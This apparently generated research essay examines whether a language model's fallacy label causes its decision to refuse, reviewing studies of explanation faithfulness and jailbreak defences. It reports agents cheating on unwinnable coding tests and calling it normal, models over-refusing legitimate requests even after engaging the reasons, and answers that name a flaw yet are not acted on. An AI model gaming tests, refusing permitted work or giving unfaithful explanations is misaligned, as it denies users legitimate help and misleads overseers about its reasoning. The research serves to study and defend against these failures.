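# Testing whether a language model's named fallacy drives its decision to refuse

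## Does naming a bad argument change whether a model refuses?

Improper requests to a large language model often come with an argument for why the act is acceptable. A developer can prompt or train the model to name the flaw in that argument before it answers. But a reader cannot tell from the reply alone whether naming the flaw helped cause the model's decision to refuse or comply.

A user asks a model to help word an expense claim for a private dinner, arguing that the claim is fine because "everyone in my team does it". The model writes "appeal to common practice" and then refuses. Exactly the same reply could come from a model that refused at least partly because the argument was bad, which is the natural reading, or from one that refuses every request to charge a private dinner to an employer. In the second case, naming the fallacy would have had no effect on the decision to refuse.

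### Rationalisations, labels and decisions

The user's remark about the team is a rationalisation, an argument offered to make an improper act look acceptable. *Rationalization as performative pretense* gives a similar example, "It's not cheating because everyone else is doing it too". Criminologists have studied such arguments since 1957, when Sykes and Matza proposed that offenders mostly accept conventional norms and use justifications to suspend them before the act. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a review of five decades of this research concluded that the justifications are common among offenders but that their causal role is still in dispute. The question about language models is similar, except that a tester can repeat the same request as often as necessary.

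The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry uses a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. The dinner argument belongs to the *ad populum* family, which appeals to what people widely believe or do. A fallacy label is what the model writes before its answer to name the faulty argument in the request or state that there is none. The decision is whether the model then gives the requested help (complies) or withholds it (refuses). *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models turn down harmful requests, reports full compliance in 17% of cases and partial compliance in another 4%, so a tester needs a rule for classifying partial answers before collecting replies.

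Models also write rationalisations of their own. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe how a factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases their search for reasons. Roughly similar text appears in the chain of thought that many models write before their final answer. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, sorted the sentences of 1,018 harmful or partly harmful chains of thought into sixteen categories. One covers sentences that attribute a benign motive to the user to justify helping, and another covers sentences that recast the request as permissible.

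An experiment with AI agents (models that act through tools) contains rationalisations both in the input and in the models' own words. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) set agents coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In some teams, the input included a message from a scripted teammate, which announced that it had cheated and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." Of the agents that went on to cheat, 13.7% called cheating normal in their own words, against 3.4% where the teammate stayed silent. An argument in the input can therefore reappear as the model's own justification, although this result doesn't establish whether the justification caused any cheating or only accompanied it. A fallacy label covers only the user's argument, so a model could label the dinner argument correctly, tell itself that the manager has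 probably approved the expense, and write the claim.

### Correct, plausible and faithful labels

A label is correct if it accurately describes the argument in the request, and faithful if its role in producing the decision matches the role stated or implied in the model's text. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, if the model had called the dinner argument a slippery slope and refused for that reason, the label would be faithful but incorrect.

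Faithfulness depends on what the reply claims, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the model writes that the user's argument is an appeal to common practice, but that it refuses because the dinner was private. If the label turns out to have no effect on the decision, the reply has misled nobody. In the bare version, with the label followed directly by a refusal and no other reason in sight, most readers will take the label as a reason. If it has no effect there, it is a post-hoc label: it fits the decision without influencing it. ("Post hoc" refers to causes here, since the label still comes first on the page.)

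People readily mistake plausibility for faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes it shows how the model reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

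Two of their rules apply directly to fallacy labels. People should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could judge it that way would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testers also should not grade it against answers that humans have marked as right, because those answers reflect what the model should do. So even if a model names the fallacy correctly in every request, that doesn't show whether its explanations are faithful.

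An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

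They also argue for measuring the degree of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a region of similar inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. Under this approach, it is a legitimate finding that the label matters for expense claims in one model and hardly at all for medical requests in the same model.

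### Three causal arrangements

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it. If the model names a fallacy before refusing, that label can influence the refusal, but it doesn't have to. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point with causal diagrams: the architecture permits every connection from earlier text to later text, but the model may use only some of them on a given task. Applied to fallacy labels, their scheme gives three arrangements that matter.

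- Causal chain: the request leads to the label, and the label leads to the decision. The label is then a mediator, something through which a cause has its effect.
- Common cause: a feature of the request, perhaps just the words "private dinner", produces the label and the decision separately. The two agree across hundreds of requests, and changing the label would alter nothing.
- Full connection: the request affects the decision through the label and also directly.

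Bao and colleagues call the first of these "reasoning" and the second "explaining", because in the second the model writes steps to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

The difference can be put in symbols. Let *R* be the request, *L* the label and *D* the decision, with *D* = 1 for a refusal. Writing do(*L* = *l*) means that the tester sets the label to *l* instead of leaving it to the model. Two quantities then separate the arrangements:

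effect of the label = E[*D* | do(*R* = *r*, *L* = *l*)] − E[*D* | do(*R* = *r*, *L* = *l′*)]

direct effect of the request = E[*D* | do(*R* = *r*, *L* = *l*)] − E[*D* | do(*R* = *r′*, *L* = *l*)]

In a causal chain, the request affects refusal only through the fallacy label. With a common cause, the request affects both the label and refusal, but the label has no effect on refusal. Under full connection, the request affects refusal both directly and through the label. A tester can estimate the label's effect on refusal by changing the label and keeping the request the same.

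*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of analysis on ten models with maths and logic problems. On long additions, GPT-4 showed the common-cause pattern, in which the question drives both the working and the answer. Corrupting its working lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but a misleading hint in the question lowered it to 82.6%. On multiplication, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, showed the chain pattern, in which the working drives the answer. Corrupting its working lowered accuracy from 99% to 65.2%, and the hint made no significant difference. The results below count each model on each task as one case.

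| Arrangement | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | 23% | 30% |
| Neither change had a significant effect | 27% | 3% |

These results come from older models on problems with one right answer, and the sorting relies on statistical significance, so a weak effect can be mistaken for no effect. A bigger obstacle to applying the analysis to refusals is that Fu and colleagues treat the chain as the ideal, because a hint in the question should not influence the answer to a sum. The expense request, however, contains the fact that should drive the decision, which is that the dinner was private. A direct path from request to decision is therefore welcome here, and a sensible developer may well want full connection.

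The evidence on refusals is mixed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open-source reasoning models and found that fixing a particular chain of thought substantially reduced the variation in whether the model refused or complied, so text written before the answer can matter. But a chain of thought contains much more than a fallacy label, and may include the decision to refuse. Kakkar and colleagues point out that a sentence such as "this activity is illegal" can come before a refusal or before harmful compliance. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas in 13 models, likewise found that in some models the stated justification was inconsistent with the chosen action.

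### A fallacy does not settle the decision

A label that drives the decision may still lead the model to the wrong one. Suppose a second user wants help wording a claim for a train ticket to a client meeting, which the employer's written policy covers, and gives the same reason, that everyone in the team does it. The argument is as weak as before, and "appeal to common practice" is still the correct label, but the model should help. Refusing would mean treating a conclusion as false because one argument for it fails, which is itself a well-known fallacy. Claiming the private dinner, however, is improper whatever the user says in its favour, so the model should refuse to help with it.

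Refusing a proper request is called over-refusal, and good arguments do not reliably prevent it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but this did not stop them from declining.

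Suppose a test set has 200 improper requests, each with a rationalisation, and 100 proper requests that use the same form of argument. The proper requests need separate grounds, such as the written travel policy, because in some workplaces common practice is reasonable evidence of what the employer allows. Suppose also that three models label all 300 arguments correctly.

The first model refuses whenever it names a fallacy. It refuses all 300 requests, 100 of them wrongly, and its labels have the largest possible effect on its decisions. The second model's decisions depend only on the request, so its labels have no effect. It correctly refuses the 200 improper requests and helps with the 100 proper ones. Rationalisations sway the third model, which would refuse 180 of the improper requests without them but refuses only 120 with them. Labels are useful here because writing one first counteracts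 the rationalisations and brings refusals back towards 180, without changing how the model handles the proper requests.

A tester must state beforehand what difference the fallacy label should make, on which requests, and in which direction. Otherwise any result can be counted as a success, because a changed decision can be taken as evidence that the model reasons its way to refusals, and an unchanged one as evidence that it is robust.

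### The nearest existing study

Searches of the preprint literature in 2026 found no study that fully tests whether a model's fallacy labels drive its refusals. The closest is *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), which gave eight models 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct and 270 legitimate ones. The models identified 91% of the most covertly worded improper requests as misconduct when asked only to judge them, but refused 33% when asked to do the work. Of all the improper requests that each model had identified as misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

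Meguimtsop and Acuna then told the models to state, before responding, whether fulfilling the request would facilitate misconduct. Refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 87%. They rose to 86% with another instruction, which listed ten principles of responsible research and told the models not to assist with violations, but didn't ask for a stated assessment. The gain may therefore come from instructions that bring up misconduct, whether or not the model states an assessment.

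When asked only for a judgement, the models wrongly identified about one in four of the legitimate requests as misconduct, while under the instruction to assess first they refused just 6%. If they misjudged as many when assessing first, they helped with most of the requests they had just labelled misconduct. But that rate may have been different, because the one-in-four figure comes from separate conversations in which the models had no task to perform. To find out whether a label affects a decision, a tester needs both in the same reply, with the label first.

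## Making the model name the argument before it answers

To get a label and a decision into the same reply, a tester has to specify the reply's format. That format determines which tests are possible later. It can also change how often the model refuses, for reasons unrelated to the label.

### Before or after the decision

Let *R*, *L* and *D* again stand for the request, the label and the decision. A model that writes its label first draws *L* from p(*L* | *R*) and then *D* from p(*D* | *R*, *L*). A model that answers first draws *D* from p(*D* | *R*) and then *L* from p(*L* | *R*, *D*). If this second model refuses and then writes "appeal to common practice", changing the label would not change the refusal. The written label therefore cannot have caused the decision, even if it explains the decision well.

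Even when the reply starts with the label, a reasoning model may already have named the fallacy or decided whether to refuse in its chain of thought. The tester should therefore either turn that reasoning off or treat it as part of the reply. A model may also state its decision in the same sentence as the label, as in "this is an appeal to common practice, so I can't help", in which case deleting the sentence also deletes the refusal.

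The label-last format is still useful as a control. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 improper requests with no special instruction, 80 when told to name the argument's flaw before answering, and 78 when told to name it afterwards. A label written after the answer can't influence it, so the 18 extra refusals in the label-last format must come from the instruction. Writing the label first accounts for at most two more, a difference well within chance.

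Naming a fallacy also doesn't commit a model to refusing. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four frontier models to answer 80 claims with fallacious replies and collected 23,990 responses. Depending on the model, between 19% and 51% of the responses contained the fallacy and named it immediately before or after. When the request presented the fallacies as teaching examples, the models almost never refused, and at least 89% of their responses labelled the fallacy. The models were writing fallacies at the user's request, so these results are weak evidence of how they treat a user's own bad argument.

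### A fixed list or the model's own words

With a fixed list of labels, a tester can count how often each one precedes a refusal and later swap one for another. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) offers a template, although its prompt is for classifying the rationales in a model's moral reasoning, not the arguments in a request. The prompt lists the permitted labels, including "Other" for cases where none of the rest applies, and tells the model to use their exact wording and put the most relevant first if several apply.

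A list of arguments is less useful if its categories group different arguments together. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the persuasive wording in harmful requests into six broad groups, one of which covers appeals to authority and norms. That group would probably include both "Everyone in my team does it" and a false claim that the manager has approved the dinner. If so, a tester using this list couldn't swap one argument for the other, because both would have the same label.

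A list also shows the model the names of fallacies, which affects what it writes. In Kanke's data, Grok 4.3 produced its fallacy without naming it or adding a disclaimer in 64% of responses when the prompt named a fallacy, and in 99% when the prompt only asked it to deflect the claim. The model may therefore give some labels mostly because they appeared in the prompt.

Letting the model word the label freely avoids supplying the names, but the labels then vary in length and tend to include other material, such as a summary of the request or a hint of the verdict. If a tester edits such a label and the decision changes, it is hard to tell which part of the label mattered. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible compromise by fixing four steps and leaving the text of each to the model. The first step is to identify "the key moral issue",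 a phrase that deliberately mentions no particular moral concept. For rationalisations, an equally neutral instruction would be to state what argument the user gives, if any, and whether it has a flaw, whereas "Name the fallacy" presupposes that there is one.

The format needs a "none" option. If the user cites a written travel policy and the model has to choose a fallacy anyway, it will mislabel a sound argument, and the tester can't compare a label of "no flaw" with the decision. "Other" alone is not quite enough, because it could mean that the argument is sound or that its flaw is missing from the list. The format should therefore offer "none" for sound arguments and "other" for unlisted flaws.

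Prompt wording also affects accuracy. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) substantially improved fallacy classification in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* by adding counterarguments, explanations and goals to the input. A tester who uses this method should keep that material out of the reply under test, because a counterargument could influence the decision regardless of the label the model then gives.

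### One call or two

In a one-call format, the model writes the label and the answer in a single reply. To test a different label, the tester has to replace the original, delete everything after it and let the model continue from there. Not every provider allows this. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) notes that OpenAI's interface did not let the researchers write the start of GPT-4.1-mini's reply.

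A two-call format avoids this problem. The tester asks for the label in one call, then pastes it into a second prompt along with the request. *Proactive Defense* (2025) uses this structure for a rewriting task, in which one agent lists the fallacies in a text and another receives the text and the list and corrects the problems. But the label now reaches the model as input, and a statement in the prompt may influence a model more than the same words in its own half-finished reply. A two-call test can therefore overstate how much the model relies on labels it writes for itself.

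Tags or headings around the label let a program find and replace it without changing anything else. The decision can also have its own slot. A template in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) has the model write a safety evaluation, then the single word "Reject" or "Proceed", then the response. This makes refusals easy to count, provided the tester checks that the response matches the word. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) shows how to build the comparison version without a label. It gives models the same worked examples in two forms, which differ only in that one adds a rationale of one to three sentences before the verdict.

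### Intention Analysis

In the best-documented systems that make a model write about a request before answering it, the model states the user's intention rather than naming a fallacy. These systems are designed to resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, used only prompts. They first asked the model to state the essential intention of the request, with safety, ethics and legality in mind. In a second call, they told it to answer the request in light of that intention and to follow its safety policy strictly. Harmful compliance fell by an average of 48.2 percentage points across eight models, all now old. On Vicuna-7B, it fell from 79% to 3%.

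Both prompts mention safety, so that wording, rather than the stated intention, could explain the drop in harmful compliance. Zhang and colleagues also tested a plain safety reminder that doesn't ask for an intention. On DeepSeek-67B, the reminder alone cut harmful compliance from 60% to 5.4%, and Intention Analysis cut it to 3.7%. On Vicuna-7B, the reminder only cut it to 48%. The reminder can therefore account for nearly all of the gain on DeepSeek-67B but less than half of it on Vicuna-7B. The rest of the gain may not come from stating the intention either, because Intention Analysis mentions safety twice and adds a second round of conversation.

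Zhang and colleagues also report that the method is, to some extent, robust to errors in the stated intentions. A developer will welcome this, but it should worry anyone who thinks the intention is doing the work. If refusals hold up when the intention is wrong, then its content may matter less than the procedure around it. (It depends on the error. An intention can be wrong in its details and still make the request sound harmful.)

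### Intent-FT

Yeo and colleagues found that prompted models often missed the harm in a disguised request, so they trained models to state intentions. Their method, Intent-FT, starts from 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with the plain request behind it. A separate "teacher" model received both versions and wrote a passage, between opening and closing tags, working out the plain request from the disguised one. It then wrote a safe response. The training set also contained five benign requests for every harmful one (ten for GPT-4.1-mini), with intentions in the same format. In use, the opening tag follows every request, so the model always begins by stating an intention.

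The intentions never include a verdict on whether the request is safe or harmful, because Yeo and colleagues feared that a wrong verdict at this point would lead the model to refuse a proper request. A fallacy label that names the argument but omits the verdict has the same advantage, and the tester can edit it without editing the decision itself.

The table below gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which an automated attack called PAIR succeeded. An attack counted as a success if a judge model gave at least one reply the maximum harmfulness score. Without an attack, the percentage was zero for all three models.

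| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88 | 99 | 98 |
| Safety reminder | 48 | 97 | 74 |
| Training on refusals without intentions | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| Intention Analysis prompt | 32 | 89 | 60 |
| Intent-FT | 19 | 22 | 40 |

Across all the attacks in the study, the worst result for Intent-FT was 49%, on Qwen. On 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often after Intent-FT than before it, so the gain did not come from refusing more of everything. No other defence lowered refusals on both models. The Intention Analysis prompt and the training on refusals both increased over-refusal.

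These comparisons weaken some rival explanations. Training on refusals alone did nothing against PAIR, and a safety reminder did little for Qwen. But the refusal training used only plain harmful requests, while Intent-FT used disguised ones, so either the intentions or practice at refusing disguised requests could explain the gap. A cleaner control would train on the same 100 disguised requests and safe responses without the intentions. Yeo and colleagues came closer to this in a further experiment on a version of Llama without prior chat training, comparing training on samples with intentions to training on samples without them. Intentions again reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The Intent-FT system prompt also includes an instruction to follow safety and ethical guidelines, so the treatment still contains a safety reminder.

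The extra text alone does not explain the result. Yeo and colleagues trained versions of Llama with 0 to 100 harmful examples and a fixed set of 500 benign ones. With no harmful examples, the model learned from tagged intentions but still complied with harmful requests at a high rate. That rate fell steadily as they added harmful examples, and 60 were enough for a strong defence. But each harmful example taught the model both to recognise a disguised request and to refuse it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

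In the same study, Yeo and colleagues trained models on harmful answers to undo their safety training and then applied the Intention Analysis prompt. In the example they print, the model still correctly identifies the request as harmful, but this no longer stops it from helping.

### Giving the stated intentions to other models

In one experiment, Yeo and colleagues tested the intentions without the training. They took the attack prompts that had succeeded on the original models, added the intentions that the Intent-FT models had written for them, and gave the combined prompts to the original models. Harmful compliance dropped almost to nothing for GPT-4.1-mini, substantially for Llama, and only a little for Qwen. The intentions also worked when they came from a different kind of model than the one receiving them.

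This comes much closer to testing the label than any before-and-after comparison, because the request stays the same and the receiving model has had no new training. For two of the models, text about the user's intention changed the decision. Yeo and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its weaker safety training. That is plausible, although Qwen had also refused the plain versions of these requests, so it could evidently recognise them when they were not disguised. After Intent-FT, its harmful compliance under the same attack was 22%. The training taught Qwen either to act on the intentions it writes or to refuse disguised requests whatever it writes first.

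The result may not carry over to fallacy labels, for two reasons. First, a successful attack prompt may depend on its exact wording, so adding almost any passage could make it fail. The experiment compares intentions from different models but has no condition with an irrelevant passage of the same length. Second, and more important, the added passage may simply have shown the original models what the user wanted. The training taught models to restate a disguised request in plain words, and the original models already refused plain harmful requests.

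A fallacy label gives the model much less information. In the dinner example, the request is not disguised, and the label "appeal to common practice" adds no facts about the expense. If such a label changes the decision, it must do so by changing how much weight the model gives the user's argument, which intention studies do not test.

### Telling a model to look for bad arguments

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) comes closer to the right kind of label. One model generates messages to persuade another, and the second model's prompt includes an instruction to evaluate their logic and evidence and to identify claims that are unsupported or purely rhetorical. With this instruction, several models were harder to persuade, including some that had been easy to persuade without it.

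The outcome is an opinion, not a refusal. The instruction also does at least two things. It asks the model to identify bad claims, and it warns the model that the message may contain some. The warning alone might explain the result. Meguimtsop and Acuna's instruction to assess a request first left the same doubt.

### Separating the name from the reasoning and the extra text

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has the kind of control that the intention studies lack, although it tests moral norms rather than fallacies. It uses 248 short scenarios in which breaking a norm would be convenient. In one, a hospital administrator has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for her job requires a figure under 30. The model takes her role and chooses a lettered option: enter the true figure, enter 29, or ask for an extension. In a separate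 call, it reads the same facts in the third person and judges which option is right.

In 19% of the scenarios where it was tempted at all, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct mostly chose an option it had judged wrong. That share fell to 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure from the same scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap between judgement and action.

Reblitz-Richardson then made both models write something before choosing. In one condition, they reasoned about what was at stake, with a limit of 512 tokens. In the control condition, they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, under the same limit. A forced "Answer:" followed the text in both conditions, so the choice always came at the same point. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit only 8% of the time, so Reblitz-Richardson added a control in which the restatement was cut off in the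 same way. In a final condition, run only on OLMo-3, the restatement began with one sentence naming the norm ("The norm at stake here is ...") and contained no moral reasoning.

The results are changes in the probability of the option that breaks the norm, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning against restatement | −7.7 (−11.7 to −3.7) | −35.0 (−39.5 to −30.7) |
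| Reasoning against cut-off restatement | −11.2 (−15.4 to −7.0) | −32.0 (−36.7 to −27.3) |
| Cut-off restatement against restatement | +3.4 (0.9 to 5.9) | −3.0 (−7.4 to 1.6) |
| 64 tokens of reasoning against restatement | +2.4 (−2.0 to 6.9) | −20.5 (−25.8 to −15.4) |
| Restatement with named norm against restatement | −2.5 (−3.4 to −1.6) | not run |

Effect sizes can't be compared between columns, because each model had its own set of scenarios and Llama-3.1 usually finished its reasoning. Within each column, though, reasoning about the stakes had a larger effect than an equal allowance of other text, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

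Naming the norm had its own effect, about a third as large as that of reasoning (32%, with an interval from 18% to 64%). Reblitz-Richardson's rule, set in advance, classes this result as mixed. It is still the nearest available estimate of what a bare name contributes, and it suggests that a tester should expect a small effect and plan for enough requests to detect it. Cutting off the restatement moved OLMo-3 by 3.4 points, more than naming the norm did. A neutral filler therefore has to match the label in form as well as length, or the difference in form may hide the label's effect.

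We should not assume that the figure of a third holds for refusals. The models chose from a menu and never had to decline a request. A norm also prescribes what a model should do, whereas a fallacy label only identifies one argument as flawed. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier work also found that OLMo-3's refusals draw on a narrow part of the model's representation of morality, the part concerned with harm. A sentence about a norm might therefore affect refusals less than it affects choices between options, and a sentence about a fallacy might affect refusals even less.

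Text written before the decision can also make a model's decision worse. In a further set of 264 scenarios, following a written approval procedure would let a loss fall on someone absent, and openly departing from it would prevent the loss. Reasoning still made both models less likely to depart from the procedure, by 7.6 points for OLMo-3 and 5.0 for Llama-3.1. OLMo-3 shifted towards following the rule, and Llama-3.1 towards contacting the approver, which would not prevent the loss in time. In a test of fallacy labels that includes only improper requests, a shift like this would look like an improvement.

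Reasoning reduced norm-breaking about as much without pressure as with it. On OLMo-3, it reduced the probability of breaking the norm to 72% of its value without reasoning in the scenarios with pressure, and to 73% in the versions without pressure. On Llama-3.1, the figures were 30% and 32%. Reasoning therefore seems to make the models more cautious in general rather than help them resist pressure in particular, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate extra effect under pressure. A fallacy label might likewise raise refusals by making the model more cautious about every request, including those in which the user offers no argument.

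## Comparing the label with the argument and with the decision

When a reply contains both the label and the decision, a tester can check two things without changing anything. The first is whether the label correctly describes the argument in the request. The second is whether the model refuses more often after naming a fallacy than after writing "none". These checks can't show that the label causes the decision, but they can show that the labels are too inaccurate or too uniform to be worth testing further. For example, if a model writes "appeal to common practice" on every request, its labels can't explain why it refuses some and helps with others.

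### Accuracy on a standard test set

The LOGIC dataset contains 2,449 short examples of fallacies, mostly from educational websites, sorted into 13 classes. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on LOGIC's test examples. Given only the class names, the models chose the right class 55.8% to 62.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 63.5% and 73.2% when the prompt also described patterns typical of each fallacy, which another model had extracted from labelled examples. Newer models may do better.

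Some of these errors come from the answer key. The hasty generalisation class also contains slippery slopes, so a model that correctly identifies one of these as a slippery slope gets no credit. A more serious limitation is that every example in LOGIC is a fallacy. A model could score 100% and still find a fallacy in every sound argument.

### Sound arguments of the same form

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, examine whether fallacy detectors avoid flagging sound arguments. They start from Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday reasoning. Each scheme comes with critical questions for judging whether an argument of that pattern is good. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person cited is really an expert on the subject. A climate argument that cites a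 climatologist passes this test, while the same argument citing a talk-show host is a fallacious appeal to authority.

Singh and colleagues took fallacious comments from existing test sets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments for each, on the same topic and in a similar length and tone. One used the same scheme as the fallacy but was sound because it answered the scheme's critical question. The other, a control, used a different scheme. A second model, DeepSeek, then removed the failures, most of which had drifted away from the intended scheme. This left 655 same-scheme arguments and 738 controls on the main test set, CoCoLoFa, which consists of comments on news articles. Three people checked 72 of the same-scheme arguments from CoCoLoFa and Reddit and accepted 67 as valid.

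A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa found a fallacy in 16.6% of the test set's valid comments and in 58.9% of the new same-scheme arguments. For a classifier trained and tested on Reddit comments, the figures were 5.7% and 62.0%.

Machine-written arguments might simply be harder to classify, which is why the controls matter. The CoCoLoFa classifier gave them the fallacy label that matched their own scheme 85.9% of the time, and the label of the original comment 0.4% of the time. In other words, it called a sound appeal to experts an "appeal to authority" and a sound argument from tradition an "appeal to tradition". It had learned to recognise the form of an argument without learning whether the argument was any good. (The controls are less clean than the same-scheme arguments. People accepted only 77.5% of a sample as valid, so some of the fallacy labels on them were right.)

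Ordinary benchmarks don't show this because their "valid" class is whatever was left over after collecting the fallacies. Two people sorted 183 items from the valid classes of four benchmarks and found only three sound arguments that shared a scheme with one of the fallacies. The rest were bare opinions, fragments, off-topic remarks and arguments of unrelated forms. In one benchmark, 65% of the sampled items were not arguments at all. A classifier can separate this material from fallacies by form alone. A deliberate search brought the number of naturally occurring same-scheme arguments to 13. The classifier flagged seven of these, compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments. The sample of 13 is small, but none of it came from the generation process.

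Singh and colleagues also tested three general language models without a chain of thought. One prompt listed eight fallacies and "none", and another asked only whether the argument commits a fallacy. The first two columns below each cover one kind of item and give the percentage in which the model found a fallacy when given the list. The last column gives the difference between the two kinds under the yes-or-no prompt, in percentage points.

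| Detector | Benchmark's valid comments | Sound arguments of the same form | Difference with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 |

The gap is much smaller in the two Claude models than in the classifier, and almost absent in Qwen. Under the yes-or-no prompt, all three language models flagged the benchmark's own comments more often than the constructed arguments. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading theirs as estimates for detectors in use. Their comparison with the controls was more consistent. When given the list, all three models were 25.5 to 45.6 points more likely to apply the original fallacy's name to a sound argument if it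 shared that fallacy's scheme.

A tester should measure false alarms on sound arguments written for the purpose, using the same label format as the later tests. Existing arguments that merely resemble fallacies are a weaker check. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of one such collection from Reddit, but 42.9% of the arguments that Singh and colleagues constructed from Reddit comments.

A sound counterpart to "everyone in my team does it" might be "everyone in my team claims this, and the finance office checked and approved every claim". The correct label for this argument is "none". In the train-ticket request, by contrast, the argument was bad but the request was proper. A test set needs both kinds of proper request. Those with sound arguments test whether the model reports fallacies that aren't there, and those with bad arguments test whether a fallacy alone is enough to make it refuse.

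### Recognising a fallacy and withstanding it

A model can name a fallacy and still be swayed by it, or hold its position despite failing to name it. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured only whether models hold their position, using LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions and almost 19,500 arguments for wrong answers, each using one of ten fallacies.

The model first had to answer the question correctly and then avoid accepting the false claim when it came without an argument. If it passed both steps, it faced up to three fallacious arguments for the claim. The score is the percentage of these cases in which the model had not switched to the wrong answer after three arguments. Expressing uncertainty did not count as switching.

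On one of the four question sets, average scores ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Scores varied just as much between fallacies. GPT-4 withstood 85% of red herrings and 39% of appeals to authority. Llama-3.1-405B withstood 89% of circular arguments and 19% of equivocations, which use one word in two senses. All of these models are old, and the ten fallacies don't include an appeal to common practice.

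The scores also mix persuasion by invented evidence with persuasion by fallacious reasoning. The models that wrote the arguments worked from both true facts and invented ones that supported the false claim, so a model that was persuaded may have believed the invented facts without being misled by the reasoning. Shen and colleagues screened out models that accepted the claim without an argument, but they had no comparison argument that used the same invented facts without the fallacy.

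Differences between fallacies still matter when testing labels. Suppose a model identifies slippery slopes and refuses requests that rely on them, but misses equivocations and complies with requests that rely on those. Its labels and decisions will agree across a mixed set of requests, even if the labels have no effect on the decisions. Reporting results separately for each type of argument removes this source of agreement.

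### Naming a flaw and accepting the claim anyway

The second check compares the label with what the model then does. The clearest evidence that the two can fail to match comes from *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about cause and effect. Each case gives the model a short scenario and a causal claim. Many of the claims depend on a known reasoning error, such as ignoring a third factor that drives both the supposed cause and the effect. To get full credit on these cases, the model must identify the error, ask for the missing information and decline to endorse the claim. A general remark that more research is needed doesn't count.

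In one case, the claim is that eating more chocolate raises a country's output of Nobel laureates. GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth drives both, and then concluded that the evidence weakly supported the claim.

The table shows results on 1,000 cases with known flaws. The first two columns are percentages of all cases. The last column is the second divided by the first, which gives the share of recognised flaws that the model failed to act on.

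| Model | Named the flaw | Named it without correcting the answer | Share of named flaws not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 51.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 47.9% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 51.0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 55.2% | 63% |

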